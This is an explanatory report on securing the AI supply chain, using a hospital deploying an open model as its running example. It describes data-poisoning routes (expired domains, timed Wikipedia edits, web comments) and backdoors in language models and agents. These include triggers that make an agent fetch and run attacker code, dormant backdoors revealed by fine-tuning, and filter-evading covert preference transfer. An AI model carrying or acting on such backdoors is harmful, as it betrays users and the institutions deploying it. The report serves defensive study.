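# Security of the AI supply chain, and what blockchain, federated learning and zero trust can do for it

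## The stages, parties and trust relations of an AI supply chain

An AI supply chain consists of the data, software, models, services and infrastructure used to build and run an AI system, together with the parties who supply them. The idea comes from ordinary software, where programmers have long relied on packages written by strangers. An attacker who inserts malicious code into one popular package reaches everyone who installs it. AI systems have the same problem on a larger scale. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) points out that their supply chains now include datasets, pre-trained models and the platforms for sharing them, as well as source code. An artifact is any stored object that one party passes to another along the chain, such as a dataset, model file or software package.

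### A hospital example

Suppose a group of hospitals wants an AI assistant that summarises patient files for its doctors. Training a large language model from scratch is far beyond its budget, so it downloads an open model (one that anyone may copy and run) from Hugging Face, a public hub with more than two million models. It adapts the model with its own records and medical text from the public web, then uses open-source software to make it available on the wards.

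Real hospitals do something close to this. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels built into its records system. The hospital runs the open model Qwen3-235B on its own server with two open-source packages, vLLM to do the computing and LiteLLM to control access and spread the load. Over five months, 1,028 people used the assistant. Data protection is a common reason for such designs. At Lausanne University Hospital, the setting of *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, rules forbid sending patient data to outside services. That study lists further training on medical data as one of the two main ways of using open models in health care. Keeping everything in-house protects data that would otherwise leave the hospital, but it does much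 less to protect against the many things the hospital brings in from outside, such as the model and the software that runs it.

The main part of the downloaded file is the weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm processes many examples in batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to bring the outputs closer to what the examples specify. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, starting from weights that someone has already trained.

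Security specialists classify the harm an attacker can do here by which of three goals it undermines. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see protected information, which for the hospital includes patient records and perhaps the fine-tuned model. Integrity means that the data, software and model stay as their makers intended and work properly. Availability means that the assistant works when a doctor needs it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses the same three goals in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but follows the field in calling confidentiality "privacy". This category includes attacks that extract training data from a finished model through its answers.

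### Four stages

Publications divide the AI supply chain into stages differently. NIST uses only two, training and deployment. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) uses 32, grouped in four layers, and starts a new stage wherever the likely attackers, the exposed artifacts or the means of access change. Four stages are enough to follow the hospital's system: data collection, model development, third-party integration and deployment.

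Data collection supplies the material for fine-tuning. The hospital's records come from nurses, doctors, secretaries and laboratory machines, and the public text comes from websites, journals and ready-made datasets. If the group wants graded examples of good summaries, it has to find people to write and rank them. Nobody can check all of this by hand, so the group trusts that staff entered what they saw, that the graders judged honestly, and that a web page still held its author's words when a crawler copied it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a further problem. The owner of an outside source can change its contents or its cleaning procedure without notice, and the change enters the next dataset unnoticed unless someone recorded the state of the source at the time.

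The main attack at this stage is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. The model may perform worse in general, or it may acquire a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a backdoored summariser could handle every file correctly except those containing a certain phrase, where it would leave out the patient's allergies. An attacker with access to the weights can change the model directly without altering the training data, which is usually called model poisoning.

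The base model is the largest item the hospital receives during model development. It comes from a developer through the hub, and sometimes another party has compressed it or merged it with another model along the way. The hospital trusts that the developer used the data and methods in the published description, and that nobody tampered with the weights afterwards. Tampering can also happen inside an organisation, where different teams usually handle successive steps and store the model separately between them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that one badly set storage permission could let an insider alter weights unnoticed, which would affect every downstream application.

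Recipients seem to do very little checking at this point. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanning service had publicly flagged. They found 3,757 of the models named in at least one open-source project. They then looked for recurring patterns in the code around the names in 1,156 Python files, and none of the patterns included a step to verify the model's provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it. However, a scanner's flag does not prove malice, a name in a file does not prove that anybody ran the model, and an organisation might vet models in a way that does not show in its code.

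The hospital also cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a base model. One of the three threat models in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a paper on backdoors in AI agents, is a backdoor in downloaded weights that survives later training on clean data.

Third-party integration makes the model usable by doctors. The engineers add a package to run it, another to search documents, a connector to the records system, and filters for the output. Each of these is a dependency, a software package that another package needs, and most have dependencies of their own. A dependency is transitive when it comes in only through another package. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 transitive dependencies behind 48 typical open-source projects. The hospital therefore relies on maintainers its engineers have never heard of to be honest and to keep attackers out of their accounts. If it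 rents a model from a company instead of running one, it relies on the company not to replace the model without changing its name. A customer who notices such a replacement often has no older version to go back to.

Deployment does not close the door on new material. Questions arrive, software updates arrive, and so do documents for the model to consult. At Saint-Luc the software can add to a doctor's question up to 20 of the hospital's own clinical documents and the ten most recent from a network through which care providers in Brussels exchange letters and reports, as Griot and colleagues describe. Text from other institutions thus goes straight into the model's input. The hospital has to assume that such text contains information and no planted instructions, since a model can mistake the one for the other. It also has to assume that the model now running is the one its engineers tested,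 and that whoever presents a valid credential is the rightful holder. (A credential is a secret, such as a key or token, that proves to a system who is asking.)

By this stage the hospital answers for the system but knows rather little about how others made it. Batzolis and colleagues compared the EU's AI Act with two other governance frameworks and found that the deployer takes over accountability for human oversight, logging and informing users, but typically cannot see the developer's upstream decisions. They also draw the chain as a loop. The hospital will want to use doctors' ratings and corrections in its next round of fine-tuning because they are good training material, and anything hostile that someone planted in the live system can return to the training data with them.

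### Readable and trained artifacts

Mistrust matters less where the hospital can examine what it receives, and it can do this for part of the chain. Cesarano and Monperrus separate symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts, configuration files and prompt templates, from trained artifacts, meaning model weights and everything derived from them. The logic of a symbolic artifact is written out explicitly, so a reviewer can read it or compare two versions line by line. A reviewer can also check a compiled program by rebuilding it from its source code. If the build is reproducible, the rebuilt file should match the published one bit for bit, and a mismatch reveals tampering.

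None of this works for weights. What a model has learned is spread across all its numbers, so a reviewer who opens the file cannot work out from them how the model will behave. Comparing two versions shows only that the numbers differ, as they would after any honest round of fine-tuning. Rebuilding fails because training is not exactly repeatable. Graphics processors do not always carry out operations in the same order, and because computer arithmetic rounds, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. These differences compound over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights, and a mismatch does not prove that anything is wrong. If the file matches the developer's published hash (a short fingerprint of a file), the hospital knows that it has the developer's file, but not how the developer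 made it.

In March 2026 New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the cyber agencies of seven other countries published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*. It recommends reproducible builds for models, in which users assemble the final model from its components and verify it with a checksum. This advice is sound for steps that give the same output every time, such as converting a file from one format to another. But Cesarano and Monperrus seem clearly right that no such comparison is available for training, where the worst tampering can happen.

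In practice the distinction is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Nobody reads all the code either (the 48 projects and their dependencies run to about 392 million lines), and researchers are developing ways to explain what happens inside a model, which NCSC expects to become an important tool as they mature. Still, a reviewer can read the part of the code that looks suspicious, while the hospital mostly has to rely on testing to check weights. An ordinary test will miss a backdoor unless it happens to include the trigger.

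*Securing the AI Supply Chain*, by Nguyen and colleagues, draws on 312,868 security-related posts from Hugging Face and GitHub and closely analyses a sample of 753. It sorts the problems developers faced into those of software, external tools, models and data. There were few fixes for the model and data problems, and those were often indirect.

### Attacker positions and proposed defences

How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the supply chain. The weakest attacker is an outsider who publishes content and has no account with the hospital or any of its suppliers. They put text on a web page, or documents in a public collection, and wait for someone to gather it as training data. They control only a very small part of that data.

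A compromised supplier controls a whole artifact. The supplier may be a developer, dataset publisher or package maintainer who has turned hostile or whose systems someone has broken into. An attacker can also set up as a supplier. In *Malice in Agentland*, some attackers offer training data and others offer trained weights. Supplying an artifact appeals to attackers because it can reach many users. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that one poisoned commercial medical model could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once, though the figure is a projection and they know of no such incident.

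A malicious participant has a legitimate role in making the system and abuses that role. The participant may be a person who grades summaries, or one of several hospitals that train a model together. Abtahi and colleagues treat routine insider access as the most feasible way to poison medical AI. They list radiology technicians, pathology staff and data analysts among the people who have such access, none of whom would need access to the model's code or the machines that train it. The scenarios are hypothetical and based on security experiments, not on cases from hospitals.

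The damage an intruder can do with stolen credentials depends on whose they are. Batzolis and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over the automated pipeline that tests and releases new versions. The attacker can insert a poisoned model, falsify the records to show that it passed evaluation, turn off the filters that catch odd outputs and suppress alerts to the defenders. With broad enough access, the attacker could copy patient records or shut the service down, so confidentiality, integrity and availability are all at stake. An attacker can also combine positions in the supply chain, for example by using a malicious package to steal the credentials needed for the next step.

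Batzolis and colleagues divide attackers slightly differently and include end users who manipulate a running system through its normal interface. These users are a danger, but they use their own inputs and don't need to corrupt anything a supplier delivers.

Three defences recur in proposals for securing the chain. A blockchain is an append-only ledger kept by several parties who agree on its contents through a consensus protocol. *Blockchain-Enabled Artificial Intelligence and AI Agents for Secure Data Sharing* (2026), for example, proposes it as a shared record of data and models for parties who distrust one another. Federated learning trains one model across many data holders, each of which keeps its data locally and sends model updates to a server that combines them. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request separately and grants no access based on network location.

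## Data collection: how hostile material enters training sets

An outsider can plant text or images in a training set without breaking into anything, because developers of large models gather billions of items from the public web and accept some bad data for the sake of quantity. Large models tolerate a good deal of random error, but deliberate errors are more dangerous because an attacker can make them all push the model in the same direction. Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker's material was already in the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how it would get there.

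### Lists of addresses and copies of pages

How hostile material enters a training set depends on how the publisher distributes the dataset. Many image datasets list web addresses instead of including the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion addresses with a caption for each, and anyone training on it has to download the images from the original sites. Storing the images would take several hundred terabytes, and publishing copies could cause copyright and privacy problems. The list stays the same for years while the sites on it close, change hands or replace their pictures.

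Text datasets more often start from snapshots, which are copies of many pages made at a particular time. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Common Crawl, a public archive, publishes snapshots of a large part of the web. Everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same text, but that text includes whatever was on each page when it was copied, even an edit that a moderator removed ten minutes later.

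### Split-view poisoning

In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes what an address delivers after the list is published, so people who download the dataset later get a different image from the one the publisher saw. A simple way to do this is to buy the domain, the part of an address that names the site. Site owners rent their domains, and anyone can take one over when its owner stops paying. The new owner controls every image that the list places on that domain but can't change the captions, which are in the list itself.

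Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and treated a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which of the expired names were for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The paper's table of figures for 2023 has a somewhat lower range, from 0.01% to 0.61%. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images.

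Older lists are easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones can be poisoned too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy. Its makers had spent almost a year collecting the addresses, and some of the sites had disappeared in the meantime.

The risk depends on people still downloading the old lists, so Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests there were for that dataset. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned an error for every image request, so nobody received a poisoned image.

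The researchers tested the effect on a model separately, using their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target images, they replaced 1,000 of the dataset's images, about one in 400,000, and kept the original captions. The trained model put six of the ten targets in the class the researchers had chosen.

The researchers propose publishing a hash of each image with its address, so that the downloading program can discard any image whose hash does not match. If the publisher is honest and computed the hash before the attack, this stops split-view poisoning completely. But a hash also changes when a website routinely resizes, crops or re-encodes a picture. The researchers compared the original images of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, with what the same addresses delivered in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched. A strict check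 would have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available, almost all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes and would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets and report that six of the datasets now come with hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M, its larger successor and four LAION datasets. They also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program which made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

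Protection is probably weaker than "six of ten" suggests. Users have to turn on the check in img2dataset, and the researchers say that many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already came with hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

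Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where the paper appeared, objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no new flaw. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks this protection. The reviewers have a point about novelty, but the reply matters more to anyone about to download one of these datasets, because integrity protection helps only when people use it.

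### Frontrunning poisoning

In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page shortly before the snapshot, so that the copying program saves the edit before a moderator undoes it. The attacker needs to control the page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so an edit at a random time is unlikely to end up in a snapshot. However, Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia copied its articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, which let them predict when it would copy a given article, in most cases to within about half an hour.

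They then used 18 months of edit history to estimate how long malicious edits stay up. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. From this and the errors in their predictions, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Small editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

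The researchers calculated these figures from public records and did not edit any articles. They accept that bans and edit limits would keep anyone from reaching such shares in practice. Moderators would surely notice somebody vandalising hundreds of thousands of articles in a day. That is less reassuring if the attacker targets only a few dozen articles on one subject, particularly ones that few people watch.

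Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikipedia makes its snapshots. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. Moderators took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if copying were spread over 24 hours, a single malicious edit would miss the snapshot about 89.5% of the time. The second is to hold the finished snapshot and apply any corrections by trusted moderators before publishing it. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would increase the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness.

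Both changes assume that a moderator will eventually recognise the edit as malicious, but a patient attacker could make small edits that look reasonable. Either change also seems unlikely to work for Common Crawl, because nobody moderates the web as a whole and there is no trusted original to compare a page with.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set for language models. Most of the rest come from ordinary websites, many of which let visitors write on their pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how attackers could use public comment sections to get hostile text into training data. They describe this as third-party content injection, in which an attacker uses features open to the public to put text on someone else's pages.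 The attacker does not know which pages a developer will collect, so they post on a great many.

Developers throw away most of what they crawl, and a planted comment counts only if it is still there at the end. The researchers' measure, called HalfLife, follows it through three steps:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They estimated the first probability from 181,857 pages in a Common Crawl archive, of which 3.4% had comments. For the second, they replaced real comments in the archived pages with short planted questions and answers, then ran the software that extracts a page's main text as plain text. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases.

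To estimate the third probability, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about features such as length, repetition and odd symbols kept 28.8% of the pages. A filter for English kept 40.4% of those, and a program that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% of the pages passed all the filters. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set.

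The 0.13% matters because Common Crawl supplies 97% of Dolma 3's documents, and 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the whole. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final set, which has been enough for a backdoor in experiments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that within reach of automated commenting software.

The planted text seems to have little effect on whether a page passes the filters. They score each page as a whole, and pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate of 7.2%. This also limits what an attacker can gain by careful writing. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds to get past the filters, the comments did not survive significantly more often.

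Some developers use a language model to paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini and found that how often poison survived depended heavily on its type. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, a trigger phrase for a backdoor in 6.7%, and strings of random characters in 1.2%. Paraphrasing would thus be a real obstacle to someone who needs an exact phrase in the training data, but much less of one to someone spreading an ordinary false claim.

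Advertising turned out to be a poor route for hostile text, even though a buyer can place text on thousands of sites without asking their owners. The researchers examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. In 92.9% of cases the slot was an empty placeholder. An advertising network fills the slot when a browser runs the code on the page, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

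Loading 10,000 pages in a real browser filled most of the advertising slots, but 75.9% of the advertising units were frames from another site, whose contents do not become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% did put text in the page, but inspection showed that it was all link suggestions from Google or stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles and advertisements that a site's owner places directly, so the finding applies only to automated advertising.

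The estimate for comments may well be too high. Graf and colleagues posted only on their own test site, and an archived page does not show whether the live site would have blocked the comment as spam. In a separate count of pages with comment software, only about 23% let visitors post without an account. If the same share applied to the 3.4%, an attacker unwilling to register accounts would have about a 0.03% chance of success per page and would have to try over 800,000 pages to place those 250 documents. A determined group might still manage that. All the survival figures also come from a single set of filters, and the large AI companies may use different ones.

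The researchers suggest that developers remove comments before filtering or judge them separately from the rest of the page. Developers could also treat pages with open comment forms as riskier, or compare snapshots to see which comments are new. Site owners could help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post. Removing all comments would be the most thorough measure, but it would also remove much ordinary conversation from the training data.

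### Purchased data and paid annotators

Developers also buy datasets and pay people to write, label and rank examples. Someone who buys an expired domain can change the images but not the captions. An annotator can change the labels, and a company that sells a finished dataset can change everything in it. Hashes don't protect against a dishonest seller, because they would match the seller's poisoned files.

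In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Sherman (2025) similarly argues that the usual data security tools, access controls and encryption, protect data from unauthorized people but do not remove poison from data that a developer has chosen to train on. He recommends filtering training data and taking a "know your supplier" approach, in which buyers make sure that the companies they buy from have proper protections.

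NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, tells organisations to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and to have each person who revises the data sign the revision. It also says that buyers should strongly consider asking for a formal certificate that the data contain nothing known to be compromised. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a seller who has been fooled could sign it in good faith. Signed revisions seem more useful against a bad annotator. They do not show whether a label is right, but once someone finds a wrong one, they show which account entered it and what else that account changed.

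The argument about annotators and sellers rests on the access they have, and says little about how often anyone abuses it.

### Hostile text in real training sets

The evidence for frontrunning and comment injection comes from calculation and simulation. For split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed owner and now delivered different images. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, which belonged to a domain name speculator and returned an advertisement for every image. They found none in LAION-400M, although they could inspect only a sample of the millions of domains with altered images. They showed that the attack was cheap and that people were still downloading the lists, but they found no sign that anyone had used it.

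Unwanted text does get into training data. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-4o's vocabulary, the list of text fragments that make up the model's input and output. Developers create such a list by merging characters that often occur together in a large body of text, so a long phrase gets its own entry only if it was very common there. The researchers classed 46.6% of the entries with more than two Chinese characters as polluted, and most of these were phrases from gambling and pornography sites. In mC4, a public dataset of web text, they found a news page with one gambling phrase repeated 67 times around a normal article.

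Zhang and colleagues estimate that pages related to one performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data, based on the position of the performer's name in the model's vocabulary. OpenAI has not published the data, so nobody outside the company can check this estimate. The pages are commercial spam, and nothing suggests that the people behind them had language models in mind. Still, they show that text can get through data collection in large amounts if somebody repeats it on enough pages.

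The clearest case of harm is a fraud from November 2024, when a man asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency on a particular trading platform. The platform had no official interface for such programs, but ChatGPT supplied the address of a fake one, with code that sent it the private key to the man's wallet. He lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running the program. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case and reports that the fraudsters had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust.

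To test whether this was an isolated case, the researchers used language models to turn the contents of 28,570 scam pages that were still online into ordinary programming requests. They gave more than 265,000 of these requests to four widely used models. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained an address that at least one of three detection services considered malicious. The rate for everyday programming is probably much lower, since every request was based on a scam page.

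Chen and colleagues then ran what they describe as a stress test, trying seven models released in 2025 on 1,377 requests that all four previously tested models had failed. The seven models produced malicious addresses for 12.9% to 47.3% of these requests. About a quarter of the requests already named a scam address or domain, which a model could have copied. But GPT-5, for example, gave a malicious address for 213 of the 1,035 requests that did not name one.

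Chen and colleagues infer from the models' output that scam pages had entered the training data. This is plausible because the models had no search engine, so an obscure address in their output probably came from training. It is less clear whether the fraudsters were targeting models, because documentation that deceives programmers who find it through a search can also affect a model's output if the developer's crawler collects it.

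Removing every address on a public blocklist before training would still leave some such pages in the data. The models' answers also contained working scam addresses that were missing from the blocklists the researchers had started from. After the researchers reported these addresses, the maintainers of one major list confirmed and added 62 domains.

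## Model training: what poisoned data does and whether it can be detected

In pretraining, the first and longest part of building a large language model, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Suppose a few hundred documents in that text contain the same odd phrase, followed each time by nonsense. Predicting nonsense after the phrase makes the model more accurate on these documents, so training adjusts the weights to produce that behavior. Clean documents do little to undo this because the phrase never occurs in them. The result is a backdoor, with the phrase as its trigger.

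Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. Trying random phrases to find it is impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows a quadrillion three-token phrases.

### How many documents a backdoor takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data. Researchers used to assume so, which made large models look fairly safe. One earlier study poisoned 0.1% of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

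They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual weights) from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

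The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, roughly how hard a text is to predict token by token. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, when the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data, about 20 times the share, but the result was similar. A likely explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text. If so, collecting more data does not protect a developer, and it gives attackers more places to put poisoned documents.

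However, making a model produce gibberish is a modest goal for an attacker. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests often shows only after further training. The experiments also stop at 13 billion parameters.

A separate experiment suggests that some backdoors wear off. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. But when the researchers continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate slowly fell from almost 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they compared only three mixtures and did not claim to know why. The gibberish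 experiments spread poison over the whole of training, so those models never had a long stretch of clean data that could have weakened the backdoor.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. This setup is closer to that of a hospital group adapting an existing model with a few thousand examples.

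Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) independently confirmed in *Train Once, Answer All* that poisoned pretraining data can implant a backdoor, though they did not test the constant-number claim. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and replaced 235 million of them (about 0.11%) with poisoned data. After a trigger, the model repeated far more of its prompt than it otherwise did, which could expose confidential instructions.

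### Backdoors that survive post-training

Before a pretrained model becomes a product, developers teach it to follow instructions. This stage, called post-training, uses example conversations, human preferences between answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. Developers usually choose this data much more carefully than web text, so they might hope that post-training removes anything harmful the model learned from the web.

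Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this hope in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent, which carries out requests by issuing commands on the user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

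One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths appear without the attacker's help when that company's staff use the agent. The table gives the share of test requests for which the finished agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

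| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, the rate was low immediately after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. A developer who tested the model then would probably have seen little sign of the poisoning, even with the right trigger. The rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

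The poison also did not affect ordinary performance. Across five general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

These results come from poison written as ordinary prose, such as technical notes that present the link between trigger and command as a fact. Sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command were much less effective, at 3.2% for the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean conversations overwrite a way of replying more easily than they correct a false fact. Poisoned prose is also harder to detect when filtering the data than a fake conversation.

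Hu and colleagues reasonably count success over 32 attempts, because many users will run a deployed agent many times and the attacker needs only one success. The 92.7% figure is therefore the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, not the chance that the agent misbehaves in any one attempt. An average chance of about 8% per attempt could be enough to produce it.

These main experiments also used 100 million poisoned tokens in roughly half a million documents, about 240 times as many tokens as in Souly and colleagues' 250 gibberish documents. If comments on web pages reach the training set as rarely as Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try some 385 million pages to place that many documents.

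Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison with the rare-string trigger and the largest model. With 2,500 poisoned documents, about 500,000 tokens or 0.0005% of the total, the agent still issued the command for 1.4% of requests. That amount is close to Souly and colleagues' 420,000 tokens. But a model with 20 times as much poison issued the command for only 0.8% of requests, and each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact rates are unreliable. Hu and colleagues did not test the more dangerous ordinary-text trigger with so little poison.

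The two studies do not show that agents are harder to poison than chatbots, because their measures cannot be converted into each other. The increase in perplexity measures how much the text deteriorated on average, and any nonsense counts. The agent's score is the share of requests for which it produced one particular kind of command at least once. Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish before any post-training, while the agent's backdoor had to survive all of the agent's post-training.

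Fine-tuning on clean data can even activate a backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor into image models and suppressed it before release, so the trigger had no effect until the recipient fine-tuned the model on clean data. In one test, the recipient fine-tuned a model to recognise tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. On images from a fourth hospital, the trigger changed the model's output from a correct diagnosis to "no tumour" for 71.8% of the tumour images.

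The backdoor works only if the attacker knows roughly what the recipient will use the model for and has some similar images. Still, a hospital that tests a downloaded image model and finds it clean would have to test it again after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues tried seven defences. Six either did not reliably remove the backdoor without badly damaging the model or failed after clean fine-tuning. The seventh worked only on the CLIP family of models.

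### Phantom Transfer

All the poisoned text described so far contains something a filter could look for, even if it is only a sentence about a file path. In *Phantom Transfer*, however, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made fine-tuning data in which no single example seems to contain anything suspicious.

The researchers told a language model to admire a particular target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it answer 52,000 everyday prompts as briefly as possible. They then used about 100 word patterns and three checks by another model to delete every answer that mentioned the target or hinted at it. The remaining answers were short and plain, on topics such as temperature conversion. The researchers fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked them, in 50 different wordings, to name their favourite president, country and so on.

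The admiration carried over, even between models from different companies. When the researchers deleted a random tenth of the examples from Google's Gemma-3 and trained GPT-4.1 on the rest, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time. Models trained on answers written without the instruction to admire anyone almost never named the target.

The attack survived 11 defences, one of which, random deletion, was only a control. The other ten included searches for unusually frequent words, language models that judged each example, methods that look for outliers, and paraphrasing of every answer. Some had help that no real defender would have. One language-model judge was given a full description of the attack and its target, yet flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The same kind of judge caught every poisoned example in several older attacks.

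Filtering fails here because the poison seems to be a slight slant in wording and emphasis, spread over thousands of answers that are each harmless. If a filter removes the 6% that look odd, the other 94% still have the slant. Paraphrasing changes the words but may preserve much of the emphasis. In the main experiments every example was poisoned, so there was also no clean majority to compare the poisoned examples with. Draganov and colleagues think models learn in pretraining to associate certain ways of putting things with certain subjects, but they have not identified the features responsible.

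The attack survived to varying degrees. Paraphrasing reduced the rate at which GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan from 78% to 24%, and a classifier trained on poisoned examples stopped the attack completely for one of four targets, Stalin. Reductions this large are useful if the attacker wants a strong effect, but no defence worked for all four targets.

The attacker also has to poison a large share of the dataset. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the percentage mattered here, not the absolute number. This need not contradict Souly and colleagues, because clean text seldom contains a rare trigger and so does little to weaken it, while every clean answer presumably weakens a general slant. In practice, Phantom Transfer could be carried out by a dishonest dataset seller or someone who has broken into an honest seller's systems, but not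 by someone who can only post comments on web pages.

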